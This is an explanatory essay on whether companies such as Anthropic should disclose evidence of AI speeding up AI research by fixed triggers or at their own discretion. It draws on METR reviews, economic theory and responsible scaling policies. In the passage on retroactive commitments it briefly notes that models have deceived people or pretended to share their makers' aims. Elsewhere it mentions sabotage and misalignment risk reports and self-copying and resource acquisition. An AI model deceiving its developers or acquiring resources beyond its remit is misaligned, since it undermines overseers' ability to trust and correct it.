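# Fixed triggers or the holder's judgment: deciding when AI acceleration data must be disclosed

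## What acceleration data are and who decides when to disclose them

Acceleration data are evidence of how much artificial intelligence (AI) is speeding up AI research and, through it, the growth of AI capabilities. Most of this evidence is confidential. Its *holders* are the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a few outside evaluators that those companies give access to the data under confidentiality terms. Governments and the public depend on these holders to learn how fast the field is moving.

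There are two ways to decide when to disclose acceleration data. A *trigger* is a rule, fixed in advance, that requires the holder to give notice when a stated signal appears. Under *discretion*, the holder decides at the time whether to tell anyone, when, and whom.

The best-documented case is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company disclosed in a securities filing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy concerning AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Five days earlier METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had published its own findings from inside the company. METR put the pace at roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*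 (2026).

### How AI speeds up AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development (R&D) into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI can take over anywhere from a small part of this work to nearly all of it. This process is worth watching closely because it could create a feedback loop, in which AI systems find software improvements that make the next systems more capable, and those systems find further improvements. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help.

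Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* reports internal figures on AI acceleration from the first half of 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. The company thinks both multiples overstate the real gain.

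Claude was strong at carrying out experiments that someone else had specified and weaker at choosing which to run. Anthropic asked its models for a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the best model's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

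When AI speeds up some parts of a job more than others, the slower parts limit the overall speedup. If AI did half of a job instantly and didn't speed up the other half, the whole job would go only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic had already run into it when its engineers produced more code and human review of that code became the bottleneck.

### Why outsiders see little of it

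Public benchmarks measure what a released model can do, not how much faster a laboratory works because it has the model. Chan and colleagues add that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and leave out most of the research process. Evidence from inside the laboratory is more informative. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic let it examine: metrics from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores of internal models, analyses of the AI speedup, forecasts of a future model's results, and interviews with staff.

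Mowshowitz concedes that someone who plots only Anthropic's public models can argue that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise improved at their old pace. That argument fails once the unreleased internal models are included, and the estimated speedup rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Forecasts are even less accessible, since they concern models that do not exist yet.

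Productivity figures reach the public mostly as summaries. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its February 2026 risk report on internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, none of which is fully public. A summary can also sound more certain than the evidence behind it. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

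An outside evaluator who sees such figures is not free to publish them. When METR reviewed a different part of the August report, on misaligned AI systems, Anthropic could veto publication and redact anything, though it redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The terms were looser for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was removed. METR freely stated its broadest conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative. So even when an evaluator holds the data, the developer has largely decided what is disclosed.

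### Researcher uplift and the rate of progress

*Researcher uplift* is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. It is easy to confuse with the *rate of progress*, which is how fast AI capabilities improve compared with a baseline period. The threshold that Anthropic met concerns the rate of progress, and doubling that rate takes far more than doubling each researcher's output.

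A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a worked example. Suppose that in a baseline year developers use 3 times more computing power ("compute") and their algorithms become 3 times more efficient. The two gains multiply:

3 × 3 = 9

Progress at double the rate means two baseline years' worth in one year. Since each year multiplies what came before, the result is not 18 but

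9 × 9 = 81

Now suppose that AI speeds up the research but compute still grows only threefold. To double the overall rate, algorithms then have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is 3 × 3 × 3, or three baseline years of algorithmic progress in one year.

Better algorithms require compute as well as researchers' labour, because testing ideas uses compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and compute for experiments count equally. In this model, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour. She estimates that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, which would take 4 to 9 times the labour. She raises this to perhaps 10 times because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally put their own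 uplift at about 12 times. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted evidence, and she calls her estimate very uncertain.

The same model can also be run in the other direction. If every researcher's output doubled, algorithms would progress about 1.4 times as fast, improving by a factor of about 4.7 a year instead of 3. With compute still growing threefold a year, the combined yearly factor would rise from 9 to about 14. Overall progress at twice the speed would mean a factor of 81, so doubled productivity speeds up overall progress by only about a fifth.

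Kwa (2026), also of METR, started from the eightfold rise in code. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard production function gives

uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

He then borrowed an estimate that research speed grows with labour to the power 0.55, and got an R&D speedup of about 1.8. By that formula, a speedup of 2 requires an uplift of about 3.5, less than Cotra's 4 to 9. Most of the difference arises because only Cotra allows for training compute, which also drives capabilities and whose growth AI has not sped up.

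A holder can choose which of these numbers to disclose without lying. Within a few months in 2026, one could have described the acceleration at Anthropic as 8x (code), 4x (what staff reported), 2.8x (Kwa's uplift figure) or 1.8x (his R&D speedup figure). A rule that requires notice "when AI doubles research productivity" and one that requires it "when AI doubles the rate of progress" might well take effect a year or more apart.

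### The four parts of a disclosure rule

Any rule about disclosing acceleration data has to specify four things. The *signal* is what someone measures or observes. The *threshold* is the value or condition the signal must reach. The *determination* is a formal finding, by a named person or body, on whether the signal has reached the threshold. The *duty* is what the holder must then disclose, to whom and by when.

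The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has all four. The signal is the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The threshold is double the baseline rate, with a further condition about AI's part in causing the increase. The company makes the determination itself, and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, give final approval to the risk reports in which such findings appear. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic has a duty to send any heavily redacted risk report that covers it to at least one outside reviewer and ask that reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The company must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses risks from automated research well beyond those it has already analysed publicly.

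The signal, the threshold and the duty all require judgment, even though the threshold contains a plain number. Someone must choose a measure for the signal and decide which models to include, and the unreleased ones alone moved the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. To tell whether progress has reached the "double" in the threshold, someone must first estimate how fast it would have been without AI's help. For the duty, the policy lets the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust that helps choose the board judge whether a report is "significantly redacted".

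The room for judgment turned out to be widest in determining whether the threshold had been met. In August, Anthropic's public position was that the speedup was below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), however, METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's published report and the wording of the policy that the company had probably already met the condition. Anthropic published its own finding four days later, basing it on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day before that filing, it had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. As Zinner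 points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. Still, informed readers applying the same numerical threshold could date the crossing almost four months apart.

Trigger and discretion are therefore the two ends of a range. Three invented rules, each a single sentence, mark out the ends and a point between them:

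- Fully automatic: "When the developer's capability index, which software computes every month by a published formula from all its models, released or not, has risen for six months at twice its baseline rate, the software sends the figure to the government the same day."
- Fully discretionary: "The developer will inform the government about acceleration if and when it considers this appropriate."
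- Mixed: "When the index has risen for six months at one and a half times its baseline rate, the developer's safety officer must, within two weeks, either notify the government or give an outside reviewer written reasons for not doing so."

Nobody has anything to decide on the day the automatic rule takes effect. People made the decisions earlier, when they chose the index, the baseline and the six months, and if they chose badly, the software will send its notice too soon or never. The discretionary sentence leaves all four parts open, so it is hard to see what would count as breaking it. In the mixed version, the index determines when a person must decide whether to disclose. This makes it a *notify-or-explain rule*, under which the officer must either notify the government or record reasons for not doing so that someone else can examine. Anthropic's policy is closer to the discretionary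 version in its signal and determination, and closer to the automatic version in its duty, which has deadlines set in days.

### What is at stake in the timing

Late notice leaves other people less time to respond, and the faster progress goes, the more they miss. By the policy's arithmetic, a six-month delay covers a threefold gain at the baseline rate. At double that rate, it covers a ninefold gain, as much as a full year at baseline. Cotra argues that the acceleration could also compound, in which case the later months of a delay would matter most. Institutions do not speed up to match. Chan and colleagues observe that understanding a new technology and working out a response already takes years, and that officials who have to hurry may adopt restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable.

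Disclosing how a company sped up its research may help rivals do the same. Anthropic lists trade secrets among its grounds for redaction, and it told METR that the material it removed from the November assessment "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, publishing everything could add to the acceleration that governments would want to hear about.

A single figure such as 1.97 gives a competitor little to copy, but training metrics and a breakdown of how compute was used could give it a lot. It also matters who receives the data. Chan and colleagues suggest that some measures should go only to outside auditors or key government decision makers, or to governments as industry-wide totals. A holder could therefore give early notice that it has crossed a threshold while withholding most of the evidence, but anyone who receives only the notice has to trust that it is accurate.

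## Deciding whether to bind in advance: the case for and against if-then commitments

A developer that adopts a trigger gives up some future freedom so that others will believe its promise now. AI companies have been trying this since 2023 with *if-then commitments*, which are promises to take stated measures if an AI system reaches a stated capability. Most concern safeguards and have little to do with disclosure. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first of these commitments, withdrew its most demanding one. The argument for binding oneself in advance is older than AI policy and starts with a puzzle in economics.

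### How a sound promise becomes unattractive to keep

A government that always does what is best at the moment can end up with worse results than one that follows a fixed rule. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this can happen even when the government is well informed and well meaning, because people anticipate what it will do. In one of their examples, everyone would be better off if nobody built houses on a flood plain. But once the houses are up, the government's best course is to protect them with dams. Builders know this, so they build, and the government pays for dams it would rather not have needed. Builders have no reason to believe an announcement that there will be no dams, but a law against building on the plain would prevent the problem.

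A two-period model isolates what goes wrong. Let π₂ be the later policy, x₁ what people do beforehand, x₂ what they do afterwards, and S the value of the outcome to society. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people's behaviour responds to policy. A government that decides only when the second period arrives chooses π₂ so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

Someone who could fix the later policy at the start would choose it so that

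(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The added term is the effect of the expected policy on earlier behaviour, multiplied by the value of that behaviour. It drops out of the calculation by the second period because nobody can change what people have already done. The two conditions agree only if the term is zero, which means that nobody acted on the expectation or that their acting on it made no difference.

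Suppose a developer promises in January to tell the government if AI doubles its rate of progress, and the government believes this and decides not to send in its own inspectors. To use invented numbers, being left alone is worth 10 to the developer, and reporting would set it back 6, partly through new regulation and partly through rivals who learn that such a speedup is achievable. In January the promise looks good, because keeping it would leave the developer with 10 − 6 = 4, while making no promise brings nothing. In October the pace doubles. The inspectors have stayed away all year, so the developer already has its 10. It ends up with 4 if it reports and 10 if it keeps quiet. It is now better off breaking the promise, even though nothing has happened that it didn't foresee in January.

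If the government can work this out too, it won't believe the promise and will send the inspectors. The developer then gets 0 instead of the 4 it could have had, because it was free to change its mind.

It would report in October if silence were expensive enough. Say the developer puts the chance that others find out at p, and would then lose L. It reports when

p × L > 6

L has to be more than 20 if the chance of discovery is 30%, and more than 40 if it is 15%. The threshold is high for acceleration data because outsiders see so little of them, which keeps p low. A promise to disclose therefore needs either a heavy penalty or someone else with access to the same data.

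Kydland and Prescott assume a government that shares society's goals throughout. A developer has interests of its own, and may be tempted to stay silent when that is bad for everyone else. But Kydland and Prescott's result also covers a developer that sincerely believes, when the time comes, that breaking its promise is best for the world. Good intentions don't make later decision makers count the effect of their choices on earlier expectations. In their account, that takes some other mechanism, and patents are a familiar one. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, yet hardly anyone proposes to decide this case by case after the inventor has done the work.

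Their main example, inflation, suggests another drawback of discretion. A government that surprises people with inflation can lower unemployment for a while, but once people expect the inflation, unemployment is no lower and prices still rise. Similarly, if everyone knows that a developer reports only when doing so suits it, its silence could stop reassuring them, even in years when there is nothing to report.

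### The cost of writing the rule early

All of this assumes that whoever writes a rule knows what to put in it. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) examines the effort needed to find out. In Kaplow's terms, a legal *rule* gets its content before people act, as with a speed limit of 100 km/h, while a *standard* gets its content afterwards, when a court decides whether someone drove at a reasonable speed. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply because drivers must guess what the court will think and the court must decide each case.

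Whether a precise rule or a vague standard takes less work overall depends on how often the law applies. Suppose that writing the rule takes 100 more days of expert work than writing the standard, but the rule saves 5 days each time someone applies it. The rule makes up for the extra work after 20 cases. Speeding happens millions of times, so it is worth legislators' time to think hard about the exact speed limit.

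A developer would apply a disclosure rule every time it checks whether its pace of AI progress has doubled, including when the answer is no. The first doubling will happen only once at each company, and perhaps only the first company's will matter much. If that crossing were the only case, Kaplow's reasoning would favour discretion, because on the invented figures, writing a rule for a single case wastes 95 days of work. But if a dozen developers each checked two to four times a year, they would apply the rule 24 to 48 times a year, and within the first year it would save at least as much work as it took to write. The drafters could also reuse most of their work for the next threshold, at three or four times the baseline pace.

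Kaplow's comparison also relies on a court that can rule after the fact. A judge who decides in March that someone drove recklessly in January can still compensate the victim and warn other drivers. If a court finds in March that a company should have given notice in January, it can punish the company but can't restore the lost two months. And under discretion there is usually no court at all, since the holder both acts and judges whether it acted properly. Kaplow's other main point also favours a rule: people are more likely to do what the law requires if they can easily find out what that is before they act, as a safety officer must when deciding whether to write to the government.

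*Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) makes a better case for discretion. It considers a regulator that doesn't know how much compliance costs. By waiting to set the requirement, the regulator can watch what firms do, infer their costs and choose a more suitable level, but firms that guess wrong in the meantime have to pay to adjust. Waiting is most attractive when costs are very uncertain and adjustment is cheap, which fairly describes the first years of reporting on acceleration. However, firms that are large relative to their market will behave strategically to influence the eventual requirement, an opportunity they don't have when a rule is already in force. Only a handful of companies hold acceleration data. If they all report late and say little, a regulator waiting to learn from them may conclude that early reporting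 is impractical.

### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky described the general design of if-then commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He had worked with METR on the first such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic. Under this design, a developer names a capability, which Karnofsky calls a *tripwire*, and the safeguards that must be in place by the time a model has it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model or stops developing it.

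Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person he describes is college-educated and has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet these conditions shouldn't even keep the model.

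Nobody can test for the tripwire directly, since that would mean asking amateurs to build weapons. Karnofsky describes a range of substitutes, starting with the most realistic. Volunteers can attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials, some with the model's help and some without. A human expert can also play a future model in a chat, so that researchers can see where advice helps most and build quick automated tests around those points. The simplest substitutes are question sets much easier than the real task, and a model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire. Since these simpler tests can only show that a model is far away, he suggests leaving a buffer by requiring the safeguards when tests indicate that the capability is near.

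Part of the appeal of if-then commitments is political. People who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who never expect them can sign the same commitment, because the second group thinks it will have to do little more than some testing. Likewise, someone who doubts that AI will ever double the pace of progress gives up almost nothing by agreeing to report it if it does. A tripwire also gives test designers a definite target and managers a deadline for having safeguards ready.

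What makes a good tripwire is the subject of a second paper. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, asks for five things:

- a plausible account of how the capability could harm society;
- safeguards that are hard to put in place, since a developer can simply adopt easy ones as soon as the risk looks at all plausible;
- very large potential damage, on the order of a real chance of a $100 billion catastrophe or a substantial chance of a $10 billion one;
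- a description definite enough to guide a *limit eval*, meaning the hardest relevant test that someone could actually run;
- a reasonable prospect that the capability will arrive soon.

One of his six candidates is the ability to automate AI research and development or dramatically accelerate it. He also treats it as an early warning for research in other fields that AI might come to automate. This capability fits some of the criteria awkwardly. Faster AI research harms nobody by itself, and the danger is how quickly it could lead to the other five capabilities. A limit eval would have to test a whole laboratory, because the speedup depends on how staff, models and computing power work together. He deliberately leaves aside enforcement, transparency and accountability, so the paper offers little guidance on who should be told when a tripwire is triggered.

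In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky called the work on if-then commitments "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 might look ill-conceived a year or two later. He acknowledged that nobody can ever completely rule out that a model has a tripwire capability. He also acknowledged that voluntary commitments won't stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that if only the responsible companies make them, the others may pull ahead. For that case, he accepted an escape clause letting a company drop its commitments if someone who didn't share them was close to building a more capable model.

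He also thought if-then commitments were a poor fit for risks that build up through many small incidents, where noticing and reacting may work better than promising in advance. Acceleration looks more like these risks than like a weapon, because it rises by a few per cent at a time and nothing in particular changes when it reaches two. But people have to be told about it before they can react, and a notice would tell them even if the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

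Karnofsky expected the commitments to become enforceable in stages. More institutions would publish voluntary versions over the next one to two years while early adopters learned what worked. Formal industry standards and outside audits would then start to matter, and regulators could begin turning proven practices into law perhaps two years on, in late 2026. Some of this happened on time. Williams and Freund (2026) report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that by March 2026 eleven other companies had followed Anthropic with similar frameworks, and that laws in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on them. In the 2026 essay *responsible scaling policy v3*, Karnofsky judged that lawmakers had largely adopted the requirement to have such a policy but were far from requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause.

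### When the promised measure is a notice

Nearly all of these if-then commitments require a safeguard or a halt when the condition is met. Requiring disclosure instead changes the tradeoffs of making the commitment.

Defending a model against the best-funded state hackers may take years and slow a company's whole research programme, while a notice to a government office takes a few days. Any further burden depends on what the recipients do with it. This makes a notice an odd candidate for an if-then commitment under Karnofsky's second criterion, since a developer can adopt such an easy measure at once without waiting for a tripwire. A serious alternative is to report the rate of progress every quarter, whatever the figure, which removes the argument over whether anyone has crossed a line. But routine reports are easy to make vague and easy for officials to leave unread. A quarterly schedule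 can also leave a gap of almost three months just when the pace is changing. A developer could easily combine the two by reporting regularly and sending an extra notice when the figure passes a stated value.

Missing a notice is also harder to excuse than missing a security standard. A company that hasn't met a security standard can say, often correctly, that nobody knows how to meet it. Karnofsky cites the research organisation RAND as saying that its highest level of protection for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, isn't currently achievable. A company can't say the same about sending a notice. It might say that it didn't know it had crossed the threshold, or that the contents were too sensitive, but an outsider can check the first claim against the company's records and address the second by accepting a shorter notice.

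A notice is also harder to reverse than other measures. A developer can lift a pause after a week or relax a filter that blocks too many harmless requests. It can correct a mistaken notice, but it can't make a regulator or a rival forget it. A holder with discretion therefore has a reason every month to wait for another month of data, because it can still report later but can't undo a report. A fixed trigger limits the waiting but causes some false alarms that nobody can fully undo. It makes sense to set a low threshold for a confidential notice to a few officials, who can ask questions and drop the matter if there is no problem, and a higher one for a public announcement.

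### The retreat of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, contains no such promise. The company still plans to carry out some of its old commitments whatever its competitors do, but the more demanding ones became recommendations for the whole industry, which it will argue for but won't follow alone. It now publishes its own safety plans in a "roadmap" as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and openly grades itself on them. The change did not weaken any safeguards already in operation.

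The acceleration threshold was already hard to apply before the rewrite. Under the earlier version, a model crossed one threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. The company then had to write a detailed case explaining the risks from models with misaligned goals and how it had reduced them. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than the company liked. It had therefore promised to write sabotage risk reports for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, without waiting to settle whether the model had crossed. The company could take this precaution because the threshold required a document, but it could hardly have halted training just in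 case.

Karnofsky led the rewrite and gave his reasons in *responsible scaling policy v3*, speaking for himself and not for the company. The most important one for disclosure is that a drastic "then" can sway the people who judge the "if". Finding that a model had crossed the next research or weapons threshold would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. He expects risk reports to be more honest when an unwelcome conclusion carries no self-imposed penalty.

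He also thought that some of the promised safeguards were out of reach. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to secure model weights against state-backed attackers by then, short of a pause that might last years. Promises had worked when the goal was hard but achievable. For example, Anthropic's commitment to resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) got many busy teams to cooperate on work they would otherwise have neglected. When the goal was out of reach, staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to succeed, or keep making small improvements and hope that the deadline came late.

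Karnofsky now expects a long period, which he calls the grey zone, in which a company can neither rule out danger nor convince anyone of it. He had once imagined a single line that a company would cross at a moment when it could persuade others to act. Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping with weapons was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work alone in the grey zone would look alarmist. More generally, Karnofsky has very little confidence that anyone can write down in advance the conditions under which a unilateral pause would be wise.

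Most of these reasons are weaker when the commitment is only to send a notice. A company can do that, and it can describe a grey zone without first resolving it, by reporting that the pace has roughly doubled, that the plausible range is wide, and what it doesn't know. The person making the finding is under less pressure because the consequences are smaller, but some pressure remains, since a notice that may draw regulators' attention gives the company some reason to find a speedup of 1.9 rather than 2.

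Officially, Anthropic gave a different reason, which was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quoted an executive saying more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

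Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, first reacted negatively to the change but later came round to it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the promise but use its escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little to the danger even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something in return. They preferred the third option but worried that competitors would weaken their own commitments without offering the extra transparency. They added that Anthropic could have made less demanding commitments, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability.

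### What the company owed for the old promise

Critics replied that people had already acted on the old promise. On their account, some had taken jobs at Anthropic because of it, others had toned down their criticism, and the company's supporters had cited it as evidence that voluntary commitments could stand in for stricter law. None of that could be reversed in February 2026, like the houses already built on the flood plain in Kydland and Prescott's example. Several critics agreed that the promise had become unworkable and should be dropped, but they rejected the idea that dropping it would do no harm.

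It is debatable how firm the promise ever was. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second widened this to any case where another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. So the commitment was always conditional, as Williams and Freund point out, but the company gave the impression that it was binding and failed to correct that impression. Karnofsky wishes the original policy had given it less strongly.

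Karnofsky's broader reply is that people should judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. He wants some resistance to such changes, but less than he has met since he began pushing for this one in February 2025. This is reasonable advice for a plan, but it doesn't work for a promise, because choosing whatever seems best at each moment is the policy that Kydland and Prescott showed to be self-defeating. If everyone followed it, no company could gain trust by committing itself, even if it wanted to. Karnofsky is right that keeping a harmful promise for its own sake helps nobody. Companies should therefore promise less and make those promises binding, and a duty to report is among the few things in this field that are small enough to promise.

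A voluntary policy is a weak place to put a duty to notify. Anthropic revised its policy four more times in under five months, reaching Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July. Some of the changes tightened the policy. In April, for instance, the company gave the trust that helps choose its board the power to request outside review of a risk report. But a holder that can rewrite its duty to notify within months of the event it covers has kept most of its discretion.

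A more radical response to drifting standards is to make the commitments *retroactive*. Companies would act as if they had been bound since 2020 by the commitment a sensible person would have written then, before anyone had grown used to the present models. Such a person might well have said that developers should stop if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its makers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close. On this view, companies should therefore pause until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed and the companies have put them in place. Whether a model strictly met the condition matters little, since companies should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

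The retroactive test guards against the real problem of moving a threshold each time a model approaches it. But nobody actually wrote the commitment in 2020, so nobody relied on it, and the main reason for keeping a promise is absent. Anyone who writes it now also knows which conditions models have already met. Real early thresholds have also turned out to be mistaken. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources as grounds for stricter safeguards, because it had decided that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, didn't call for them. That change could be seen as learning or as drift, and the retroactive test can't distinguish the two.

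Acting on an imaginary promise makes more sense for disclosure than for pausing. A company that pauses gives up a great deal for something it never agreed to, but it sacrifices little by publishing from its records the dates when it passed earlier milestones, and old figures are less useful to rivals than new ones. Anthropic wouldn't even have to imagine a threshold. It could apply one it set and later abandoned, the automated entry-level researcher, to each model since and report when it thinks the first one crossed.

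### How far competition excuses silence

Anthropic's argument about competitors is about falling behind, since a developer that stops training loses months of progress. Sending a notice doesn't interrupt training, so the argument can apply only to the information the notice reveals.

The February policy is good evidence that the company saw it this way. In the same document that withdrew the promise to pause, Anthropic took on new duties to inform that didn't depend on what anyone else did. It would publish a risk report every three to six months. The reports would include models used only inside the company if they posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. In them, Anthropic would acknowledge when it considered the danger high in absolute terms, even if its own contribution was small. If it went ahead partly because others were doing so, it would describe how it compared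 with them and what it had done to alert the public and governments. The old escape clause had also kept a duty to inform when it relaxed the duty to stop, since a company that used it to lower its safeguards was supposed to press the US government for action.

Under these duties, the company writes the reports, judges its own progress and decides what to remove, which Williams and Freund describe as grading its own homework. The company was also slow to commit to outside review. Karnofsky's explanation was that a reviewer sees highly sensitive material and speaks with great credibility, so a company has little recourse if the review is unfair. This concern applies to handing over the evidence, where competition does matter. Competition matters much less for simply stating that the pace has doubled. Rivals would still learn from a public statement that doubling is possible, but they needn't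 learn anything from a confidential notice to a government.

A developer may still fear that such a notice will lead to regulation. This becomes a competitive problem only if officials act against the company that reported and leave alone the ones that kept quiet. That is a real danger under a voluntary scheme, where the most forthcoming company gets the most scrutiny. It goes away if every developer has the same duty to report, so the danger is a reason to put the duty into law rather than drop it.

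In one respect, the competition argument favours disclosure. Anthropic kept its promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that it leads by a wide margin, or strong evidence that all its close competitors have their risks under control and it does not. Karnofsky admits in *responsible scaling policy v3* that companies find it very hard to know such things about each other, especially about models that a competitor uses only internally or is still training. These promises may therefore never take effect, because Anthropic lacks the information that a duty to report acceleration would produce. A government that received notices from every developer could tell each one whether it was alone in speeding up, without revealing any secrets.

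Karnofsky objected to a unilateral pause partly because the company that paused would lose influence. He argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, and that a company that has dropped out can't propose one. A developer that reports a doubled pace and keeps working is still in the lead when governments read the letter.

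## Choosing what to measure

A developer that promises to report a doubling in the pace of progress needs a way to measure that pace. Ideally the measure would show changes early, vary little by chance and be easy for an outsider to check, but no available measure does all of this. Benchmark trends come closest to measuring progress itself, but they react slowly because they depend on finished models. Figures on code, staff time and computing power are available sooner, but converting them into a rate of progress takes a lot of guesswork.

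### Benchmark scores and task length

A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so analysts combine many benchmarks into one index. The research group Epoch AI publishes such an index, and Cotra notes that METR reported its result for Anthropic on an internal version of it. Such an index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so analysts can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The slope of the index over time is the rate of progress. Anyone can calculate this rate for released models by running the benchmarks, but only the developer and the evaluators it gives access to can do so for unreleased ones.

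Faster research doesn't affect the index until someone has trained and tested a better model, and it takes several models to estimate a slope. Suppose the pace doubles overnight and an analyst averages over the past twelve months. After six months the average is only 1.5 times the old pace, and it takes a year to reach 2. A shorter window would react sooner, but it would contain fewer models, so chance would affect the estimate more.

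Analysts can also get very different slopes from similar data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. A rule that uses an index must therefore specify the method of analysis as well as the threshold. More data doesn't always help. METR says much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

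*Task length* is easier to picture. METR times human experts on a large set of tasks and runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the experts take, that it completes half the time. METR can measure this for any model it can run, without the developer's records.

Estimates of the longest time horizons are the least certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's test set had few tasks that long, their human completion times were more often guesses than those for shorter tasks, and the model already succeeded at nearly all the shorter ones.

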